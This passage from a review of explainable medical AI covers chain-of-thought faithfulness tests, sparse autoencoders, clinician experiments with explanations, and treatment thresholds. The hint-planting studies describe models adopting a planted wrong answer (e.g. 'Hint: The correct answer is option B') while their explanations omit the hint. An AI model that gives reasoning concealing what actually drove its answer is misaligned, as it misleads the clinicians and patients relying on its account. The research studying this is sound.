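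Bolla and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. One model, MiniMax, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and all six models tended to score lowest where they answered most consistently. A question may be easy because several clues point to the same answer, in which case even a model that reasons properly should score low. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models use shortcuts on easy questions.

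The score can also be too high, because models sometimes change their answers even when the clinical details stay the same. When the researchers reworded the newborn's case three times without changing those details, GPT-4o-mini switched to a different genetic disorder once. For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. This may also help explain why wrong answers scored higher, since low-confidence answers are more likely to change after any edit to the question. A fairer test would delete uncited facts for comparison and remove related clues together.

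Redundant information matters much less when researchers remove the only source of the answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced the X-rays with a blank grey image. The larger version of MedGemma gave the same answer as before to 85% of the questions. Some answers would match by chance, but the result is still a strong reason to doubt the model's descriptions of how it read an image.

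In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) addressed redundancy another way, by checking whether the written reasoning changed as well as the answer. They made small clinical edits to exam questions, such as replacing "mild" with "severe" or altering the patient's age. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went on reasoning about the acute form. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

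Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models were therefore usually right to keep their answers, but a careful reasoner would often have mentioned the new fact. Xu and colleagues also cut or altered steps in the models' reasoning and asked the models to continue from there, which hardly changed their accuracy. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, and note that this is a weaker criticism than saying it misdescribes what does. Most of their models were small and already old by 2026, so the 72.9% may not apply to the systems that hospitals would now buy.

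Tests that alter a model's reasoning can also mislead. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that an image-reading medical model may follow altered reasoning simply because somebody supplied it. The model's answer would then change even if the model does not normally depend on its own reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can avoid the problem of redundant clues by adding a clue to the question instead of removing one. They add a hint towards a wrong answer, see whether the model switches to that answer, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

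Afolabi and colleagues added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to the same 100 questions. ChatGPT-5 chose that wrong answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, although all three had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but that didn't stop it from following the hint.

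Developers train these models to follow instructions, and a line that gives the correct answer is close to an instruction, so it isn't surprising that the models complied. The missing acknowledgements are more worrying, because a doctor would read an ordinary medical argument for option B and have no way of knowing that the model would otherwise have argued for option D. Afolabi and colleagues searched for acknowledgements using a list of key phrases, so they could have missed some subtle ones.

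*CRoS* (2026) uses stricter scoring. It includes only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and it looks for acknowledgements only where the model then switched to the hint's wrong answer. This makes it much more likely that the hint caused the switch.

In September 2026, Linzmayer and Elhadad published a larger test with a newer model, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They used 8,627 questions and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and added either an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong answer or a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% after the bare statement. The other two models were easier to mislead, and the bare statement worked better on them too. The bare statement had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 when it seemed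 to come from the patient, but it was very effective when it seemed to come from an authority.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then compared the full chain of thought with the shorter response that a user sees, on 1,153 of the questions. In the two models that expose their full reasoning, the chain of thought omitted the planted sentence in 2% to 19% of cases, while the visible responses of all three models omitted it in 10% to 93%. GPT-5.4's responses omitted the bare statement 87% of the time, and 61% of those responses had adopted the wrong answer. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, and other leading developers do the same with their models, so a doctor using such a model sees only the less complete account.

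Hospital records can contain misleading hints that nobody planted. A doctor may record a mistaken diagnosis, and colleagues may copy it from note to note until it looks like established history. The "probable lung cancer" in the referral letter could affect a model in the same way, and the model's explanation might mention only the nodule's ragged edge.

In a further experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which a small model had followed the planted sentence without mentioning it. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. The more of the chain they kept, the more likely the model was to give the wrong answer. The written steps therefore influenced the answer, even though they didn't mention the planted sentence that had influenced them.

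### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless somebody has checked it by other means. They set four requirements: each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should include every important cause, and the logic should be sound. They worry that researchers already rely on unchecked chains of thought. Of the 1,000 papers they sampled on the technique, 35 were about medical AI, and 14 of those treated the chain of thought as a true account of how the model worked.

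Defenders of chain of thought reply that when a model can't solve a hard problem in one pass, it has to work it out in the text, much as a person does long division on paper, so the text is part of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for both positions. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, but models also go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer.

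This distinction probably explains much of the disagreement. Many models can answer medical exam questions without reasoning, so these questions are a poor way to find reasoning that a model needs. Xu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not generally make the open models in their main comparison more accurate than asking for the answer alone. An agent such as MIRA, which has to choose its next test based on the last result, may depend more on what it writes. The deletion studies described here don't cover that kind of work, so their low scores shouldn't be applied to it without further study.

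Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, since an explanation that omits one influence may still describe the others correctly. Better training might make explanations more faithful. In one comparison they cite, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, while the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 did so only 7%. Barez and colleagues doubt that progress alone will solve the problem, partly because some earlier research found less faithful reasoning in larger models.

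People also rationalise, and patients don't usually ask for proof that a doctor's stated reasons were the real ones. Barez and colleagues answer that other evidence, such as documents and professional licensing, provides a check on people in critical jobs. They add that researchers can inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

The most practical defence of a model's explanations is that they can be useful even when they aren't its real reasons. If a model recognises a case from its training data but explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine, a doctor can still check that explanation. This is a good reason to keep asking models for their reasoning, but checking a justification can't show whether the model would have recommended something else if the referral letter had been worded differently. A model can also write about a patient's wishes even if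 they had no effect on its recommendation.

### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which separate the overlapping patterns in a network, let researchers study a model without relying on its own explanations. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text or an image as a long list of numbers called activations. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

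Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used the standard form. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates the features *z* and then uses them to rebuild the original list as *x̂*:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to make this quantity as small as possible:

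$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term grows as the rebuilt list differs more from the original. The second grows with the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Renzulli and colleagues applied this to a chest X-ray model and expanded its 512 activations into 8,192 features. They showed MedGemma the X-rays that most strongly activated a feature and asked it to name what those images had in common. To test the name, they asked MedGemma to pick out matching X-rays from a new set, half of which activated the feature. It was more than 70% accurate for 21 distinct features, such as "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations" (fluid around the right lung, perhaps in separate pockets). Only two of the X-ray model's original activations passed the same test. But 21 is a small share of 8,192, and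 about 30% of the features never became active.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked with 909,873 CT and MRI images and report that ten features recovered 87.8% of one model's performance at recognising anatomy. Performance was measured by AUROC, on which guessing already scores 0.5. The ten features scored about 0.80, still impressive for so few, compared with 0.91 for the full set of activations. The researchers also found that an autoencoder could rebuild the activations of an untrained network quite accurately, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the features mean anything.

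Naming a model's features shows what it can represent, but not what it uses to reach an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan went further with a small version of MedGemma, which sometimes changed its answer when they reworded a question about an X-ray. One feature responded to the question's tone. It was highly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but almost inactive for "Big heart?", which means the same thing. Formal wording made the model less likely to answer yes.

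Researchers took 158 cases in which rewording a question had changed a language model's answer, and reversed the change in one internal feature linked to the question's tone. On average, this undid about 45% of the shift towards the new answer, and it restored the original answer in 15% of the cases. Switching the feature off for every question reduced changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. A doctor would be unlikely to learn from the model's chain of thought that the politeness of the question had affected the diagnosis. Tone explained only part of the problem, and the finding comes from one layer of one model answering yes-or-no questions. Putting every question into a standard wording, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, also reduced changed answers, to 12.4%.

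Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally works that way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using. Redundancy, this time inside the network, can also cause the opposite mistake. If two routes lead to the same answer, switching off a feature that the model uses may change nothing.

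An autoencoder might eventually show whether an imaging model that assessed the 74-year-old's nodule had responded to a ragged edge or an old scar. But Wesp and colleagues' images covered only normal anatomy, and most of the named features in Renzulli and colleagues' study describe large patterns, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. In both studies, another AI model named the features, and medical experts have yet to check the names.

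## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

An explanation that describes the network only loosely may still help the doctor decide what to do about the 74-year-old's nodule. Heat maps or written reasons help patients if they lead doctors to biopsy more of the cancers and fewer of the scars. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. In most of the careful experiments, the advice accounted for most of the benefit. The explanation added little on average, though it improved some clinicians' decisions and worsened others'.

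### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Studies often mix up doctors' trust in the software, their confidence in the diagnosis and their accuracy. An explanation can raise trust and confidence without changing accuracy, so that a doctor feels better about the decision but still sends the same patients for biopsy.

Average accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether doctors reject bad advice as well as follow good advice. An explanation that only makes the software more persuasive leads them to follow more of both. If the software is usually right, their average accuracy goes up even though they make more mistakes when it is wrong.

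In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians looking for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, trusted the AI software more and felt surer of their diagnoses when it gave explanations. Their accuracy rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Across medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues also found stronger evidence that explanations increase trust than that they improve decisions. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations improved it. Only six tested directly whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Two of these found that they did, and two found that they made the problem worse.

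### Skin photographs, lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. Everyone got the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some people also got a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Overall, its help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

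| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when it was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like that, but most other people wouldn't. When the AI was right, the written explanations had their clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images in cases where dermatologists had rated the written explanations as poor. People were probably responding more to the fluent writing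 than to the medical content.

Written explanations still gave the largest average improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. By a rough calculation from the table, a written explanation gained 4.8 points compared with the prediction alone when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people kept responding the same way, the explanation would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. An AI with good overall accuracy could fall below this on rare conditions or on groups of patients missing from its training data.

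In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of many different skin conditions. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did in this sample, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that adding explanations did not make the doctors detectably more accurate.

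Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, which is plausible, but the physicians got only one case in nine right on their own, so their accuracy could not fall much. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. A larger share of the students than of the physicians got cases right only when the AI was right. The researchers call such people "deferential", although the label also covers someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then made a different mistake.

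The written explanations did help the physicians judge how likely their own answers were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI. That could matter in practice, since a doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Committing to a view first

About half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. The rest saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way for both lay people and physicians, but the share of deferential participants tended to be higher among those who saw the suggestion first. Among physicians, this increase was largest in those who received written explanations, at 19 percentage points.

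Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this a weak point in the protection that expertise gives, but the evidence is thin. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so 19 percentage points is about four people, and each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Asking doctors to write down their own view first takes little effort and seems sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to better diagnoses.

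### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Other experiments have followed the same clinicians through three stages: working alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The important comparison is between the second and third stages, because the difference between the first and third also includes the effect of the prediction.

Ud Din and colleagues rate a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues among the strongest of this kind. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. When neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the heat map, they switched to a wrong answer 31% of the time.

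In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. The researchers then added explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks. The error fell to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant.

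Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. The researchers tested whether age, experience, earlier opinions of AI or other factors predicted who would benefit, and found none that did. Participants who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but a hospital would only learn who found them helpful after people had used the tool.

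The explanations in this study also made participants slightly more confident, but their trust in the model, if anything, fell slightly. Some said the model's way of estimating age did not match their own, and one found the explanations "very confusing".

The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so at every stage the clinicians would, on average, have done better by copying its answer. Clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, so this was an unusual test. But with any system that is more accurate than its user, an explanation that encourages independent thinking can lower accuracy unless it also helps the user recognise the system's mistakes.

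Explanations have sometimes improved clinicians' average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations, a small but statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they correctly cleared. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

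Studies with weaker designs can show much larger effects. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists were 96.7% accurate without heat maps and 99.9% accurate with them. But they had already read the same scans once before they saw the heat maps, so the second look may have helped them as much as the heat maps did.

### Faulty explanations and faulty advice

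In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad explanations could make advice less useful. Their software recommends an insulin dose and lists the ten factors that supposedly influenced it most, such as recent blood sugar readings and earlier doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with the doses recommended by a panel of specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the software's recommendation, and 0.89 when the explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Clinicians' confidence rose much more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

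For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling the items and the amounts they supposedly contributed. The software's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for clinicians with only one to three years' experience. The result is harder to interpret because the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, and it is sensible for a doctor to become less confident after reading nonsense.

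Even the correct explanations in this study could hide faults in the dosing model. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and the engineers then added rules that pushed later explanations towards accepted medical knowledge. One rule discouraged the software from listing a rise in blood sugar as a reason for a lower dose. The specialists agreed with the final explanations more often, but the rules did not change the dosing model itself. If the model did respond to high blood sugar in a dangerous way, the explanation would be less likely to reveal it. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem because their model displayed a pattern that made no medical sense.

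Results are more discouraging when the AI's advice is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. People designed these explanations by hand, so software might produce better or worse ones. In a smaller study, ten clinicians accepted 86% of an AI's predictions whatever kind of explanation they saw, even though the test included deliberate mistakes. Another team tracked physicians' eye movements and found that the physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

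More detailed explanations don't seem to solve this. In another of the stronger studies in the review, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasing amounts of explanation, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. They became less accurate as the detail increased, and their trust in the system didn't increase.

### How strong is the research?

Few of these studies could answer the question alone. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images and judged eight to be at low risk of bias. About two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and none measured what happened to patients. Four of the studies took place during real or nearly real care, with mixed results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. In another, at three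 centres, a system with real-time explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed studies of trust published up to March 2023 and found only ten that qualified. Explanations increased trust in five studies and made no difference in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their complexity and coherence. None of the ten studies had a low risk of bias. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the clinician had been trusting the software too little.

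Some experiments could not have detected the harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so following it was always the right choice. In other experiments, accuracy was already too high to improve much. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, which was above 95%, and nobody worked without an explanation. The format did affect trust, which was highest for highlighted text. A supplier that chose the format doctors trusted most would therefore have picked highlighted text without significantly improving accuracy.

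### What clinicians say they want

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Most of the clinicians wanted short, optional explanations. They preferred trends they could act on, such as a rising breathing rate, to facts they already knew, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Several also asked how certain the prediction was. They thought explanations would matter most for junior staff, complicated patients and unfamiliar tools, and less as people learned how reliable a tool was.

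Six of the 14 clinicians said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation, "I would probably always take that seriously." The researchers also showed the group two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. This disagreement problem troubled the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study, but it did not trouble the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient either way.

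Their attitude makes sense for an alert, which a nurse can check at the bedside within minutes. It is less reassuring for the 74-year-old, because the biopsy that would check the software's recommendation carries the risk the patient may want to avoid. The interviews used only examples of correct alerts, so they don't show how the clinicians would respond to a convincing explanation for a false alert.

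*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with clinicians about software that identifies high-risk patients in HIV care. Before deciding what to do, the clinicians wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient. They also expected to compare its predictions with their own judgement for some time before relying on it.

### When explanations help

Explanations seem to help most when they give clinicians information they lack and can check. In an experiment summarised by Rosenbacke, Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays, with and without marks explaining the AI's advice, to 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. The marks made the first group more accurate, but the radiologists, who already knew where to look, did not improve significantly. Less experienced clinicians also gained the most in the insulin study, but faulty explanations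 harmed them the most, so a hospital can't assume that explanations will benefit its junior staff.

Lay people sometimes do better than they did with the moles, perhaps because they can check the AI's reasons. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people reading radiology reports. On tasks where both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right answer. A reader can compare an explanation with the words of the report, but somebody without training can't easily judge whether the edge of a mole is irregular enough to matter.

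The type of explanation also matters. A review by Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits from examples and comparisons. In one study of 16 readers, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, showing ten participants evidence for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy and helped them trust the AI more appropriately. Explanations in clinical terms also look promising. Seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with explanations based on clinical concepts, while ten in a separate study rated heat maps of prostate scans poorly because the highlights were often in the wrong place. These groups were very small. The review's strongest evidence for altered images was a randomised experiment that measured trust and satisfaction among 118 people who were not medical experts.

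Comparison probably works because it lets the doctor do more than agree with the software. For the nodule, the software could show similar nodules that turned out to be cancer alongside others that turned out to be scars, and the doctor could judge which group this one resembles. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the similar images all had the same label as the AI's prediction, so they could only support it, and they made lay people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

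A hospital can't assume that any of these formats will work with its own staff and software, but it can test them. The test should compare the decisions clinicians make when they see only the prediction with those they make when they also see the explanation, and report results separately for right and wrong predictions. It should also include many more wrong predictions than clinicians would see in a normal week. A system that is right 95% of the time makes about two mistakes in 40 cases, which is too few to show whether an explanation helps clinicians catch them.

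## Where do value judgements enter a medical AI's recommendation?

In the experiments on explanations, researchers scored clinicians against a known right answer, such as whether a mole was a melanoma. The doctor deciding what to do about the 74-year-old's nodule doesn't yet have such an answer. Even if the model's estimates were perfect, so that exactly a quarter of the patients it put at 25% had cancer, recommending a biopsy would still require a judgement about how bad it is to leave a cancer growing and how bad it is to put a needle into a harmless scar.

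### From a probability to a recommendation

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which acting is better than waiting. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the idea to work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975, in the field of medical decision analysis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which starts from the patient's utilities for four possible outcomes:

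| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy now | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
| Wait and rescan | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |

The benefit of acting when the disease is present is *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃. The harm of acting when it is absent is *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. If *p* is the probability of cancer, the biopsy has the better average result when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

The patient who watched a brother die of lung cancer might weigh benefit to harm at 9 to 1. That gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so with a 25% chance of cancer this patient should have the biopsy. The patient who is tired of hospitals might weigh them at 1.5 to 1, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, so this patient should wait.

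Software with a fixed alert level of 20% would recommend a biopsy to both patients, and with a level of 30% it would recommend that both wait. Either way, one patient gets the wrong advice even though the estimate is correct, because the developer who chose the level has made the decision for both.

Patients disagree about what they want done at the same level of risk. *Strategies for the Management of Solitary Pulmonary Nodules* (2022) reports a survey of what people would want done about a lung nodule. At a 30% chance of cancer, 53.5% of participants preferred surgical removal. At every probability in the survey, most preferred some type of biopsy to observation, which suggests that patients who would rather wait are a minority that a fixed rule could easily overlook.

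Clinical guidelines contain fixed numbers too. Guideline Central's *Evaluation Of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules* suggests repeat scans for a solid nodule over 8 mm when the chance of cancer is below 5%, and it also recommends asking patients what they prefer. If 5% were the threshold for a biopsy, it would suit someone who gave the benefit of a biopsy 19 times as much weight as the harm.

Part of that ratio is medical fact. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* puts five-year survival at about 65% for early lung cancer and 10% for late disease, and this gap is the main reason to act. But a patient who waits three months probably won't lose all of that benefit, since the next scan may still catch the cancer early. Thresholds also differ between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely,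 because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung.

A biopsy is strictly a test rather than a treatment, so the full problem has two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. Above the higher threshold, the surgeon would operate on the nodule without a biopsy.

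### Separating the evidence from the patient's weights

Djulbegovic and colleagues rewrote the threshold so that the facts from trials and the patient's preferences appear as separate terms:

$$P_t=\frac{RV_H\cdot H_{rx}}{RRR\cdot M}$$

*M* is the risk of serious harm from the untreated disease, *RRR* is the share of that harm that treatment prevents, and *H*ᵣₓ is the risk of serious harm from the treatment. Trials can supply all three, but only the patient can supply *RV*ₕ, which is how bad they consider the harm from treatment compared with the harm from the disease.

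For example, a medical AI might have to decide whether to recommend a blood thinner for a suspected clot. Using invented figures, an untreated clot causes serious harm in 40% of patients, the drug prevents half of this harm, and 2% of people who take it have a serious bleed. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as the harm from a clot, the drug is worth taking when the probability of a clot is above 0.02/(0.5 × 0.4), or 10%. If the patient thinks a bleed is three times as bad, this threshold rises to 30%.

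This formula works when a model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease now. Many risk scores instead predict a future event that treatment could prevent, such as a second clot. Using the same formula for them would count the clot twice, once as the disease and once as the harm it does. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain, which removes *M* from the denominator. The threshold for the event becomes 0.02/0.5, or 4%, for the first of these patients. A hospital that mistakenly used 10% would not treat some people who stood to benefit from the drug.

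The value judgement remains even when the diagnosis is certain. When *p* is 1, the rule is to act if *B* is above zero, and a frail patient with a proven cancer may reasonably feel that, for an operation, it isn't.

Djulbegovic and colleagues admit that doctors have not used the threshold model widely, partly because its results often seem implausibly far from the probabilities at which doctors treat. That is a reason to be careful with the formula, but developers still can't avoid having a threshold, because software that turns a probability into a recommendation has one even if nobody worked it out.

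### Choices made before the patient arrives

The alert level is one of the last choices a developer makes. Yu and colleagues find value judgements at every earlier stage, including in the kidney-function equation, which is simple enough to work out on a calculator. Its developers fitted it mostly to data from Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well it worked for many other groups. They aimed to match direct measurements of kidney function, which take more work, as closely as possible. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for race, with only "Black" and "non-Black" as categories, because this improved the match.

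The race adjustment in the equation for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate from the same blood result. In 2020, major US hospitals began to object that this could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant and that it treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended a version without race to balance accuracy and fairness. Every version was readable, and the dispute was about what the equation should achieve.

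A developer must also choose what a model predicts, and a bad choice can go unnoticed for years. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US health systems used to find patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital in the study automatically enrolled everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. It wanted to enroll the patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

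Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. At the enrolment cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients in the group getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed this problem. Explaining a single score might not have exposed it either, since a faithful list of reasons would probably have contained sensible items such as recent hospital stays. The developers needn't have intended the problem, because cost was convenient to measure and, by some tests, a good stand-in for health.

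The way developers measure accuracy contains a judgement too. Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one mistake each. In the threshold formula, this amounts to setting *B* equal to *H*, which means acting only above 50%, and neither of the two patients with the nodule would want that. Yu and colleagues mention decision curve analysis as an alternative. It scores a model separately at each threshold *t*, using the numbers of true positives (*TP*) and false positives (*FP*) among *n* patients:

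$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer, while at 40%, one and a half are enough. A hospital can use this to check whether a model is useful for patients with either threshold before knowing which one a particular patient has.

### Feedback and instructions in language models

Language models acquire further priorities from the people who rate their answers. Raters rank several responses to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work. Yu and colleagues say this raises the question of whose values the model has learned, as well as which ones. Isaac Kohane, one of the review's authors, argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025)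 that this stage raises deeper ethical problems than biased data does. Researchers have since begun to measure the priorities that models end up with.

Whoever writes a model's instructions can change those priorities again, as Yu and colleagues did by giving GPT-4 different roles in the case of the short 14-year-old. As his specialist, GPT-4 wrote to the insurer that his bone age of 15 left little time for growth hormone to work, and urged approval. As the insurer, it cited the same bone age as a sign of normal growth and refused to pay. As his parents, it told him that his height did not define him.

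Two of these results are less striking because the instructions required the specialist's letter to request treatment and the parents' letter to discourage it. For the insurer's letter, the model was told only to reply to the doctor, so the refusal came from the model's own assumptions about what an insurer would want.

AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the outline of a conference panel that Kohane moderated, notes that patients can normally assume their doctor shares their goals to some extent. They have less reason to assume this about software that a hospital or insurer has set up, particularly if they can't see its instructions. Harvard Magazine reports that patients and clinicians have sued over insurers' use of opaque algorithms to decide which care to authorise.

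### Ranking treatments by somebody else's goal

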